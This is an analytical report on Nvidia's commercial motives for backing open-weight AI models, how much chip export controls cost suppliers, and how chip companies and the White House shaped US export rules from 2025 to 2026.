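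The signatures of OpenAI and Google look harder to explain, since both earn money from closed models that free ones could undercut. But no signatory promised to publish anything, and a company can support other people's right to release weights while keeping its best model private. Both companies have also published open-weight models that were weaker than their leading ones. This fits the finding in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that a developer has less to lose from openness when its model is only slightly ahead of the free alternatives. Google and Amazon also have a reason to support open models, because they rent chips to people who run them.

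Anthropic sells closed models and has no chip business, so it had a commercial reason not to sign. It has also warned for years about the misuse of powerful models, and either motive could explain its absence. Nvidia's investments probably didn't decide who signed, because Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and only OpenAI signed.

### Shares in laboratories and neoclouds

These shares are the main evidence against a simple version of the theory. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). That is roughly 15 times the amount in its open-model plan, which comes to about $3.9 billion over nine months.

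At the end of July, Nvidia (2026) valued its stakes in private companies at $47.9 billion, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It held almost as much in publicly traded companies, for a total of about $96 billion. The notes on these holdings give totals but no amounts for individual companies, so outsiders can't tell how much is in closed laboratories. In her commentary on the October results, Kress describes the investments as focused on frontier laboratories, infrastructure financiers and other private companies.

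A shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic gains when the laboratory can charge high prices, which gives Nvidia a reason to dislike free models. Gains on shares made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the six months to July, but fell to $1.8 billion in the following quarter.

Nvidia's chip business is still far bigger than its investments in AI laboratories. The company made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October. If free models made all its shares in the laboratories worthless, it would lose about as much as its main business earns in four months. A larger danger is that the laboratories would stop buying chips, and the investments make sense as a way to prevent that.

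Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue and also owns the shares, so before tax and overheads it makes a profit if the shares are worth more than $2.5 billion. This is why critics worry about circular financing, in which a supplier funds the purchases it then reports as sales. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was generating its own demand.

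The calculation assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. In a shortage, another buyer would probably have paid cash for them, so the investment adds little to this year's sales. But it can change who the customers are. By financing both OpenAI and Anthropic, Nvidia helps keep at least two large rivals bidding for its products. A supplier that backed one laboratory and tried to deprive the other of chips would fit the theory less well.

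Nvidia also supports the neoclouds. Kress said its future commitments to them came to $32 billion in the October quarter. Separately, its credit guarantees had reached $118 billion, and $105 billion of that supports one data-centre project in Ohio that will house Nvidia equipment. A guarantor has to pay if the borrower can't, so a rule that left such a data centre idle could cost Nvidia money even after it had sold the chips. Kisner described the company as "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its sales and the value of its investments.

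Neoclouds are attractive customers for a chip seller because they are unlikely to design their own chips. They also particularly need open models, because closed laboratories mostly sell through their own services and the largest clouds. A small cloud firm that wants to offer a ready-made model usually has to offer an open one. Nvidia's funding for neoclouds and for open models therefore support each other.

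Nvidia's sales are already moving in this direction. In the October quarter the hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while smaller clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion. The smaller customers' purchases almost tripled in a year, and their share of the total rose from about 31% to 44%. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from open models, and some neoclouds rent most of their capacity to closed laboratories or to the hyperscalers.

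### Nvidia's own software stays closed

Nvidia is enthusiastic about openness, but not for CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Nvidia owns CUDA and designs it for its own hardware. Over nearly two decades, developers have built a vast amount of software on top of it, so a customer who moves to another chip may have to rewrite and retest programs. This is one reason Nvidia can charge so much.

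Nvidia keeps CUDA proprietary, which the theory of complements predicts because CUDA is part of the product that Nvidia wants to keep scarce. A general belief in open technology would not explain that choice. AMD publishes most of its competing software, ROCm, as open source. Easy switching helps a challenger take customers from the market leader.

The same difference matters for open models. The letter's signatories expect open weights to increase competition among chips as well as among models, because anyone can adapt a published model to run on any hardware. AMD and Intel should welcome that. Nvidia can accept it as long as most developers still find its chips the easiest to use, which CUDA helps to ensure. If rival software became equally good, open models could start to reduce Nvidia's sales.

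### Other reasons to support open models

Nvidia could be doing all this because several of its largest customers now compete with it, rather than from a general wish for cheap complements. Google and Amazon design AI chips, and a business that uses Google's closed models may never use an Nvidia product. Open models give such a business an alternative that it can run on rented Nvidia chips. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, presents the purchase as a bet that open-source AI will bring growth despite competition from major customers.

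This explanation fits the support for neoclouds especially well. It fits the letter less well, because Google and Amazon signed it and presumably didn't see it as an attack on them. In practice the motive is hard to separate from the theory, since both lead Nvidia to want many customers who cannot make their own chips. They differ on whether Nvidia would be content for an open model to run mostly on a rival's hardware if the whole market grew.

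Competition from China is another possible explanation. The letter came out in the same month as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and has "American AI Leadership" in its title. Nvidia has reason to worry that the world's developers will build on Chinese models and that Chinese laboratories will tune those models for Huawei's chips. American open models would give developers an alternative.

However, Nvidia was already publishing Nemotron models in 2024, before R1 made Chinese open models famous. Nvidia's warning to investors also counts against this explanation because it lists limits on DeepSeek and Qwen as a risk. A company whose main aim was to defeat those models would welcome such limits. Nvidia appears to want popular models to run on its chips, wherever the models come from. Chinese competition may explain why Nvidia has increased its spending, and it gives the company a patriotic argument to use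 in Washington.

Nvidia may also build models to improve its hardware. Engineers who train a large model learn where the chips are slow, and they can use that knowledge to design the next generation. According to Nvidia's May report, it had committed $30 billion to renting cloud capacity over several years, mainly for research and development, so it does a lot of its own computing. But this motive doesn't explain why Nvidia gives its models away, since it could learn most of the same lessons while keeping the weights private. Publishing them adds some feedback from outside users, but probably not enough to justify buying Hugging Face or campaigning over the law.

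Finally, Huang may believe what he says about openness. His promise to support rival chips on Hugging Face would be consistent with that, and keeping CUDA closed doesn't rule it out, since he could think that models should be open but chip software needn't be. A change of leadership might have shown how much the policy depends on him. Huang, who had put Nvidia's cash into cloud firms, suppliers and the biggest laboratories, resigned on 12 November 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Kress took over as interim chief executive and told analysts that financing suppliers was a good use of Nvidia's capital and that it was willing to help selected customers pay for data centres. Kisner expected her to continue the strategy with slightly more caution. But Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*,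 reported that Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated Huang, so the change lasted less than two weeks.

The motives overlap, and Nvidia probably has more than one. But in some situations different motives would lead it to act differently, and outsiders could observe many of those situations.

| If this motive dominates | Nvidia would probably |
|---|---|
| Selling more chips through cheap models | Support any popular model, Chinese ones included, and spend less once other developers publish enough good ones |
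| Countering customers' own chips | Favour models and clouds that depend on Nvidia, and let support for Google's and Amazon's chips on Hugging Face decline |
| Countering Chinese models | Accept or even request limits on DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Improving its hardware | Keep training large models when free ones are plentiful, but lose interest in publishing them |
| Belief in openness | Publish work that helps rival chip makers, even at a cost to its own sales |

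The warning about DeepSeek and Qwen is already evidence for the first row over the third. The next useful evidence should come from Hugging Face, whose software lets programmers measure how well the same model runs on different chips. They could repeat the measurements a few years after the purchase. If Nvidia's chips had a growing advantage, that would suggest the company was mainly protecting itself from rivals. Equal support for all chips would fit either the theory or sincere belief.

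A harder test would come if open models began to reduce chip sales, for example because a new one needed far less computation and use did not grow enough to compensate. A company that only wanted to sell chips would then have a reason to stop funding such models, while one that sincerely believed in openness would continue. So far Nvidia has not had to choose between openness and chip sales, because the two have grown together.

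## How much would chip controls cost the firms that must carry them out?

Export controls have cost most chip suppliers less than the size of the Chinese market suggests, because during a shortage they can sell the same goods to other buyers. Some of the heaviest losses have come from chips made specially for China. Limits on domestic AI development would probably cost suppliers far more, since their biggest customers would order less and no other market is large enough to replace those orders.

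### Why a shortage makes export controls cheap

Suppose a chip designer can have 100 chips made each year at a cost of 25 each. Chinese buyers would pay 110 each for 20 of them, and buyers elsewhere pay 100. The designer's profit is 7,700. Its government then bars sales to China. If buyers elsewhere are waiting for chips, they take the extra 20 at 100 each, and profit falls by 200, or about 3%. If they want only 80 chips, profit falls by 1,700, or 22%. It falls by 2,200 if the designer has already paid for the 20 unsold chips and has to scrap them.

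In a shortage, then, the designer loses only the price difference, plus whatever the Chinese customers would have bought in later years.

Supply is short and may remain so. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the summer of 2026 , and it also warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). Further up the supply chain, ASML's customers generally expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026). Some have begun discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but that the company doubts the 2027 increase will be enough.

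ASML's recent sales are a rough test of the argument. In October 2025, ASML (2025) told investors that Chinese demand would be significantly lower in 2026, and said only that it expected total sales to be no lower than in 2025. A year later it forecast sales of €44–45 billion, about 36% more than in 2025. The expected drop followed two unusually strong years rather than a new ban, and the forecast doesn't show how far Chinese sales fell. But other customers clearly wanted more machines than ASML could build.

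Nvidia has also stopped counting on China, and its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing products there (secwatch.observer). On the day it issued that forecast, the company raised its forecast of revenue growth in the following financial year from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

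### Exposure along the supply chain

The table compares how much suppliers sell to China, their gross margins, and what they could do with goods they aren't allowed to ship. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are rounded from annual results, so they are better for roughly ranking the firms than for judging where each stands now.

| Supplier | Sales to Chinese customers | Gross margin | Would another buyer take the goods? |
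|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (lithography machines) | About a third of machine sales in 2025; ASML expected a large fall in 2026 | 57.5% (third quarter of 2026) | Yes, while demand exceeds capacity |
| Tokyo Electron (other chipmaking machines) | About 40% (year to March 2025) | About 47% (same year) | Often, but less easily for machines suited to older kinds of chip |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | About 9% (2025) | About 60% (2025) | Yes for factory time; no for chips already made to one customer's design |
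| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron (high-bandwidth memory) | Little legal trade since US controls of December 2024 | Helped by high memory prices in 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia (chip design) | 8% (quarter to July 2026), including gaming chips | 74.8% (quarter to October 2026) | Yes for its newest chips; only partly for versions made for China |
| AMD (chip design) | 24% (2024), including chips for PCs | 49% (2024) | As for Nvidia |
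| Supermicro (servers) | Little legal trade in advanced AI servers | About 11% (year to June 2025) | Yes |
| Google and Amazon (clouds with their own chips) | Little, because most of their chips stay in their own data centres outside China | Not published for chips | They can use the chips themselves |

TSMC would lose the least from a ban on a particular buyer, because it sells factory time that it can give to another customer before production starts. Equipment makers depend much more on China. Chinese factories have bought many machines for making older kinds of chip, while the shortage elsewhere is mainly in advanced processors and memory. A machine barred from China may therefore not be one that a factory in Taiwan or South Korea needs.

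Memory makers can easily sell high-bandwidth memory elsewhere, but Samsung and SK hynix also own large factories in China that make other types of memory. If a government stopped the two companies from bringing in new equipment, those factories would produce less, and finding other buyers wouldn't make up for the lost output.

Nvidia's 8% represents the $7.9 billion of products that customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought in the quarter to July. But Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, shipped to data centres in China brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Gaming, workstation and similar products are unlikely to explain all the rest, because they brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Some of it is probably equipment that Chinese-headquartered manufacturers build into servers for other countries. A rule covering everything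 Chinese firms buy, wherever they use it, could therefore cost Nvidia considerably more than a rule covering shipments to China.

Server makers lose little when a legal buyer replaces a barred one, but their thin margins make a higher price very tempting. Suppose a server costs 89 to supply and sells for 100. If a buyer in a barred country offers 120, the server maker's profit rises from 11 to 31. If Nvidia received the same 20% premium on a chip that costs 25 and sells for 100, its gross profit would rise from 75 to 95. The server maker's profit nearly triples while Nvidia's rises by about 27%, so the server maker has a much stronger reason not to ask where the machine is going.

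### The H20 and the trouble with a chip for one country

The scarcity argument failed badly for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers to stay within the performance limits that the United States set in 2023. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its speed of connection to other chips, to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge cut the company's gross margin to 60.5%, when it would otherwise have been about 71%.

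Buyers outside China had little reason to want the H20, since they could legally buy faster chips and a slower chip still takes up scarce power and space in data centres. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China that summer, but it could not simply move the whole stock to another country. AMD had a similar experience with the MI308, its own chip for China, and took a charge of about $800 million.

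Nvidia sometimes orders supplies more than a year ahead and often can't cancel. A government can change its rules faster than that, so a chip may be legal when Nvidia designs it and illegal when the factory delivers it. This risk is hard to avoid, and it gives the company a reason to want stable rules as well as loose ones.

Nvidia's revenue kept growing quickly without H20 sales to China. Demand elsewhere grew fast enough to offset the loss, even though most of the unsold H20s found no buyer. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown 56% in a year to $41.1 billion, although it sold no H20s to China that quarter. Three months later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were still essentially nil, while its total revenue had risen 62% to a record $57.0 billion.

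Licences did not restore Nvidia's sales in China. The US government began granting them for the H20 in August 2025, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue in return. By its November report, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under these licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The company may also face a penalty in China for offering weaker chips there to comply with American law. In September 2025, China's competition authority reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products.

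In 2026 Nvidia tried again to sell to China, this time with the H200, an older chip that it had not designed for that market. The United States licensed small shipments, but the Chinese government restricted them, and Nvidia wrote off another $0.4 billion. Each licensed chip must also go through the United States for inspection, where it incurs a 25% tariff that Nvidia has been unable to pass on to buyers.

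This tariff matters more in a shortage. If a chip costs 25 to make and sells for 100, and the tariff applies to the full price, Nvidia keeps 50 from a sale to China and 75 from a sale elsewhere. It would therefore want to use the licence only if other customers didn't want the chips or Chinese buyers paid much more.

### Is China worth $50 billion a year?

Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year on a call with Nvidia's investors in November 2025. VectorShift's summary of the call lists both the Chinese market and Nvidia's inability to make enough chips as problems for the company. Cloud firms had sold out of capacity, and customers were already using every Nvidia chip from the last three generations.

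The two statements are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had been free to sell $50 billion of its best chips to China in 2025, it would have had to take most of them from other customers. Its revenue would have risen only if Chinese buyers had paid more or its suppliers could have expanded production. Suppliers can expand production over several years, so Huang's figure is better understood as an estimate of long-run sales than of what the controls cost Nvidia in 2025.

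Even as a long-run figure, $50 billion is an upper estimate of the damage, because Nvidia would have had to share the opportunity with Chinese competitors and persuade Beijing to allow the purchases. It was equal to 22% of Nvidia's annualized quarterly revenue at the time, but about 11% at the rate of the quarter to October 2026.

Export controls cost Nvidia little now, but the loss will look larger if the shortage ends. Nvidia would then have spare chips and be shut out of a market worth tens of billions of dollars, as in the example's case where the designer loses 22% of its profit. Because of its supply commitments, Nvidia has to consider this possibility now.

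### Keeping developers on American software

Nvidia also argues that export controls will make it lose customers outside China. CUDA ties developers to Nvidia's chips, so those who learn it today will probably buy or rent those chips later. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips will learn to use Huawei's, improve the software for them, and publish models that run best on them. Companies in other countries may then adopt those models and buy Huawei hardware to run them.

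In May 2026 Nvidia told investors that its exclusion from China had already helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. It added that export controls had encouraged some foreign governments to ask for other firms' chips. People who favour more sales also argue that these serve the national interest, because the United States has more influence over countries whose AI industries rely on American technology.

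This argument applies even when chips are in short supply. Nvidia can replace a Chinese buyer with an American one this year, but the American was probably using CUDA already, and the sale does nothing to keep Chinese programmers from learning a rival system.

The strongest reply is that the chips would immediately give Chinese laboratories more compute for training and running models, while the promised dependence might not last. American influence grows only if Chinese firms keep relying on CUDA, and their government is trying to prevent that. It has encouraged them to buy Chinese chips and restricted imports of H200s that the United States had already licensed. If the government let in more American chips, it could use them as a stopgap until domestic chips were good enough, while still requiring developers to prepare for the switch.

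Huawei's limited chip supply also weakens Nvidia's argument. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can get made, excluding Nvidia does not increase Huawei's output this year. The exclusion may let Huawei charge more and spend the extra money on research, and it gives programmers a reason to put up with Huawei's worse software. But Huawei's ability to supply the rest of the world depends mainly on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

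Nvidia can fairly reply that Chinese resistance is partly a response to American policy. After US legislators proposed requiring new features in chips, Beijing publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in weaknesses, which discouraged customers. Before the April 2025 restriction, Chinese customers had bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia's data-centre chips in one quarter. A more permissive American policy, adopted earlier, might have kept more of them on CUDA.

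The disagreement therefore depends on what the Chinese government would now allow. In May 2026 Nvidia told investors that it could not currently offer a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve. As long as that is true, looser American rules would probably win back few developers. The argument is stronger for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where the United States has required licences but there is no comparable domestic industry to protect.

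### Why Google and Amazon might gain

Google and Amazon design chips, but they also buy them from Nvidia, rent out compute and sell access to models. When a government bars a foreign buyer, these companies have one fewer competitor for scarce hardware. Suppose that redirecting the 20 chips meant for China in the earlier example lowers the price elsewhere from 100 to 98. Nvidia loses another 200, because it sells all 100 chips for less, while a cloud firm that buys 30 of them saves 60. If Nvidia instead keeps the price at 100 and puts customers on a waiting list, the cloud firm saves no money but gets its chips sooner.

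The benefit extends to the chips they design themselves, since those also need high-bandwidth memory and factory time at TSMC. Export controls can help their model businesses too. A Chinese laboratory with too few chips may have to turn customers away, as Moonshot did in July 2026, and some of them will use an American model instead.

Controls on remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country, would affect these companies differently. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which Nvidia says could bar cloud firms from serving any company with a Chinese parent. Cloud firms would then lose those customers, though in a shortage they could rent the same machines to others. They would also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

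Google's interests are likely to shift if it sells more of its own chips to outsiders. A company that mostly uses its chips itself can welcome a rule that keeps them from competitors, but one that makes much of its money selling chips will want as many potential customers as possible, as Nvidia does.

### Export controls and a slowdown at home

An export control that covers most of the world would fall between a ban on exports to one country and a limit on AI development everywhere. The Biden administration published such a rule in January 2025. It would have required licences for Nvidia's data-centre products worldwide and put most countries in a middle tier with restricted access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even under such a rule, a supplier could send more chips to American buyers as long as they wanted them.

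Limits on training or on new data centres in the United States would remove that outlet. Customers headquartered there accounted for 62% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. The company sold about $272 billion of data-centre products worldwide in the nine months to 25 October, including $152 billion to hyperscalers. At the latest quarter's pace, a 12% fall in data-centre orders would cost Nvidia as much annual revenue as Huang estimates the whole Chinese market is worth, and a 25% fall would cost it about $108 billion a year.

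Nvidia could also end up with far more unsold stock than it did with the H20. Its supply commitments of $390 billion are about 13 times what it cost to produce everything it sold in the quarter to October. If it had to write off a tenth of those commitments, it would lose $39 billion, nearly nine times the H20 charge. Its data-centre guarantee in Ohio adds to the risk, because the tenant is OpenAI, and a slowdown could badly damage OpenAI's business.

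The cost would depend largely on the rule. If developers only had to report large training runs, they would probably buy almost as many chips as before. A cap on the size of a training run might also cost suppliers little at first, because developers could use the same chips to serve customers. Over time, developers might struggle to raise money if they couldn't promise better models, and chip orders would then fall. A ban on new data centres would reduce orders at once. Nvidia warns investors more generally that restrictions on the systems used to develop frontier models could delay or stop customers' projects and reduce the number of new customers.

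A slowdown could hurt equipment makers most, because factories buy most of their new machines to expand. Suppose chip factories have 100 machines and order 35 more each year, 5 as replacements and 30 for growth. If chip production stops growing but doesn't fall, they order only the 5 replacements, and the equipment maker loses 86% of its sales. ASML is planning for growth on about that scale, so even holding chip production at its present level could be very expensive for it.

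Cloud firms also have mixed interests. If a government stopped the construction of new data centres, firms that already owned chips could charge more for access to them and would face fewer new competitors. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute might tolerate such a rule, although it could leave them with half-built sites and orders they couldn't cancel. They would have much more reason to oppose a limit on how customers may use the companies' existing chips.

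These differences should affect which rules each company fights. Nvidia and the equipment makers have reason to oppose export controls, mainly to protect future sales, while TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory can accept most of these controls during a shortage. Google and Amazon may support controls on chip exports while opposing limits on remote access. But nearly every company that sells chips or chipmaking equipment would lose heavily from a broad slowdown, so a government that attempted one should expect much more united opposition than it has met over its controls on China.

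## How have the companies shaped the rules that bind them?

Since 2025, Nvidia has usually won its fights over American export controls when the White House wanted the same result and lost when the White House did not. Other companies also lobbied, some for tighter controls. In December 2025, Nvidia helped defeat a bill that would have given American buyers priority, but within six weeks the government wrote a similar condition into its own rule. A year later, a scandal at Nvidia had brought Congress close to passing limits the company had long resisted.

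### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for AI Diffusion, a worldwide licensing rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. Most countries fell into the middle tier, where each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless its buyers qualified for special approval. American cloud firms could get general approval to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

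Nvidia and Oracle wanted the whole rule withdrawn. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret and that it would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. Microsoft, which was building data centres in several middle-tier countries, asked the government to remove the country caps but keep the security standards. Anthropic wanted a stricter version and pointed to cases of smuggling, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales".

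These requests roughly match what each company stood to lose. Nvidia wanted to sell to everyone. Microsoft could meet security standards that smaller foreign cloud providers might find difficult, so it had less reason to oppose those standards. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with foreign laboratories that need them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day seeking investment deals. Huang was there too, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi company. Nvidia got what it had asked for, but the US government might well have dropped the rule anyway, given its plans in the Gulf.

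### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia had less success at first with the H20, the chip it had designed for China. NPR reported on 9 April 2025 that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, where seats cost $1 million. The government told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, so any effect the dinner had lasted less than a week.

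Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. But the reversal also suited the administration's trade policy. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked H20 sales to a deal to restore the supply. He also argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology, an argument Nvidia had been making for months.

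By his own account, Trump asked in August for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for allowing them, and Huang bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. By November, 15% of what Nvidia had earned under its H20 licences was only about $7.5 million.

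Nvidia next hoped to sell China a weaker version of Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials talked Trump out of discussing the chip with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, when the two met in October 2025. Huang had unusually good access to Trump by then, but he still did not get permission for the sale he wanted most.

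### The GAIN AI Act

The fight over the GAIN AI Act is the best test of corporate influence in this period because large companies openly took opposite sides. The bill, led by Republican Senator Jim Banks and supported by Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, would have required chip companies to fill American customers' orders before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* describes how the Senate put the measure into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it.

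Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips. American customers have ordered 90 of them, and a Chinese buyer with a licence wants 20 and will pay more. Without the act, Nvidia can send 20 to China and make some American customers wait. With it, Nvidia can send only 10, or none if American orders rise to 100. So the act would have worked much like a ban while chips were scarce, but restricted very little once Nvidia had chips to spare.

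Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill. Amazon and Microsoft buy many of Nvidia's chips and would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Anthropic rents compute from cloud firms and competes with Chinese laboratories, so it could gain both from its suppliers' better access to chips and from its rivals' worse access. All three may also have believed the security argument, but none had to give up sales to support the bill. Anthropic supported it even though Nvidia had agreed to invest in the company only weeks earlier.

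Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. If that was always true, the act would have required little more of it than paperwork. But Nvidia was also telling investors that cloud firms had sold out of capacity, and with so many American customers waiting for chips, the act could have blocked almost any sale to China. Some of those customers also competed with Nvidia. Amazon, for example, could in principle have delayed Nvidia's sales to China by ordering more of its chips.

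The White House opposed the bill too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) explains that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sided with Huang on chip exports because he thought China would be slower to develop its own technology if it depended on American technology. The bill would also have limited what Trump could offer Beijing in trade talks.

Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington on 3 December 2025. A few days later, congressional leaders published the final defence bill without the act. Lawfare attributes its removal to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The procedure helped them. The Senate had voted on its version of the bill in public, but a small group of leaders settled the final text in private, when a lobbyist has to persuade far fewer people to remove a clause than to defeat it in a vote.

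### What the companies spent

American companies must regularly report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but they don't have to divide the money by bill. Nvidia's filings show $640,000 for 2024 and about $5 million for 2025. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia reported about that much for all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent less on this bill alone.

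The eightfold rise in Nvidia's lobbying spending in a year shows how much more Washington had come to matter to it, but its budget was still small for a technology giant. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft each spent well over $5 million. Anthropic spent about $3 million. Together, the companies that supported the GAIN AI Act therefore had much more lobbying money than Nvidia, but they lost. They spread that money over many other issues, such as tax and competition law, and may have cared less about this one.

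Lack of money probably didn't limit anyone's lobbying. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 averaged more than $5 million every six minutes. The filings also don't put a dollar value on a chief executive's conversations with the president, which may have mattered more than all the lobbyists Nvidia hired.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, just after congressional leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25%. The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, as it scores more than six times as high on BIS's performance measure.

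The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The limits are a performance score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, so AMD gained from a change for which Nvidia had lobbied much more visibly.

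The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, that the sale will not delay any American order, and that making the chips will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is very close to what Banks wanted. However, the rule relies on the exporter's own certification, which BIS says it will check, and it allows for normal delivery times. The government can also change a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

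A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to users in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The rule also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. These conditions leave almost no room for another chip like the H20, since a chip made only for China has no American sales to base a quota on.

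An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list users in China and several other countries who would access the chips remotely.

The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its share. The old presumption of denial still applies to shipments that go to China from anywhere but the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the United States first. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump imposed a 25% import duty on such chips on 14 January, the day before the rule took effect. Collecting the money on import avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% deal.

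BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comments, as the export control statute allows. Companies' written comments on the 2022 rules left a record of who had asked for what. When officials draft a rule after private conversations, there is no such record, so it is harder to tell whether Nvidia, its American customers or the White House wanted each condition.

### A government with a stake in the sales

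Taking a percentage of chip sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them. Officials who refuse a licence give up revenue as well as disappointing a supplier. If Chinese buyers spent $50 billion a year, Huang's estimate of the whole market, a 25% duty would raise $12.5 billion. That is more than 60 times the 2024 budget of BIS, the agency that has to decide whether the sales are safe, which was about $191 million.

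The $12.5 billion is only about a quarter of one per cent of federal revenue. The money goes to the Treasury, and the officials who review licences get none of it. Governments also tax cigarettes while discouraging people from smoking. Actual H200 sales in China have been so small that the duty for the second quarter of 2026 was probably below $250 million. According to Faisal, Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

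During a shortage, the duty also discourages Nvidia from exporting, although it rewards the government for allowing exports. That reward would probably matter more in a slump, when Nvidia would have unsold chips and might accept a much lower margin.

The precedent may be a larger problem. If a chip is too dangerous for China to have, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer. Once a government has sold one permission, suppliers have good reason to think that others are for sale, and to put more effort into bargaining over rules than preparing to follow them.

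### The bills of 2026

Trump's approval of the H200 prompted another attempt in Congress to control chip exports. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. His bill would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block each licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another adversary. Sacks opposed it. But a source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* thought a coordinated media campaign against the bill had improved its chances. Mast's committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, according to Forkast.

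Senators took up the same idea. Axios reports that Banks and Warren were working on a bill that Warren called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, and that Anthropic's chief executive was pressing members of Congress to restrict chip sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would also put American buyers first. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports to adversaries would not make chips harder for American customers to get. Under the January rule, the exporter gives that assurance.

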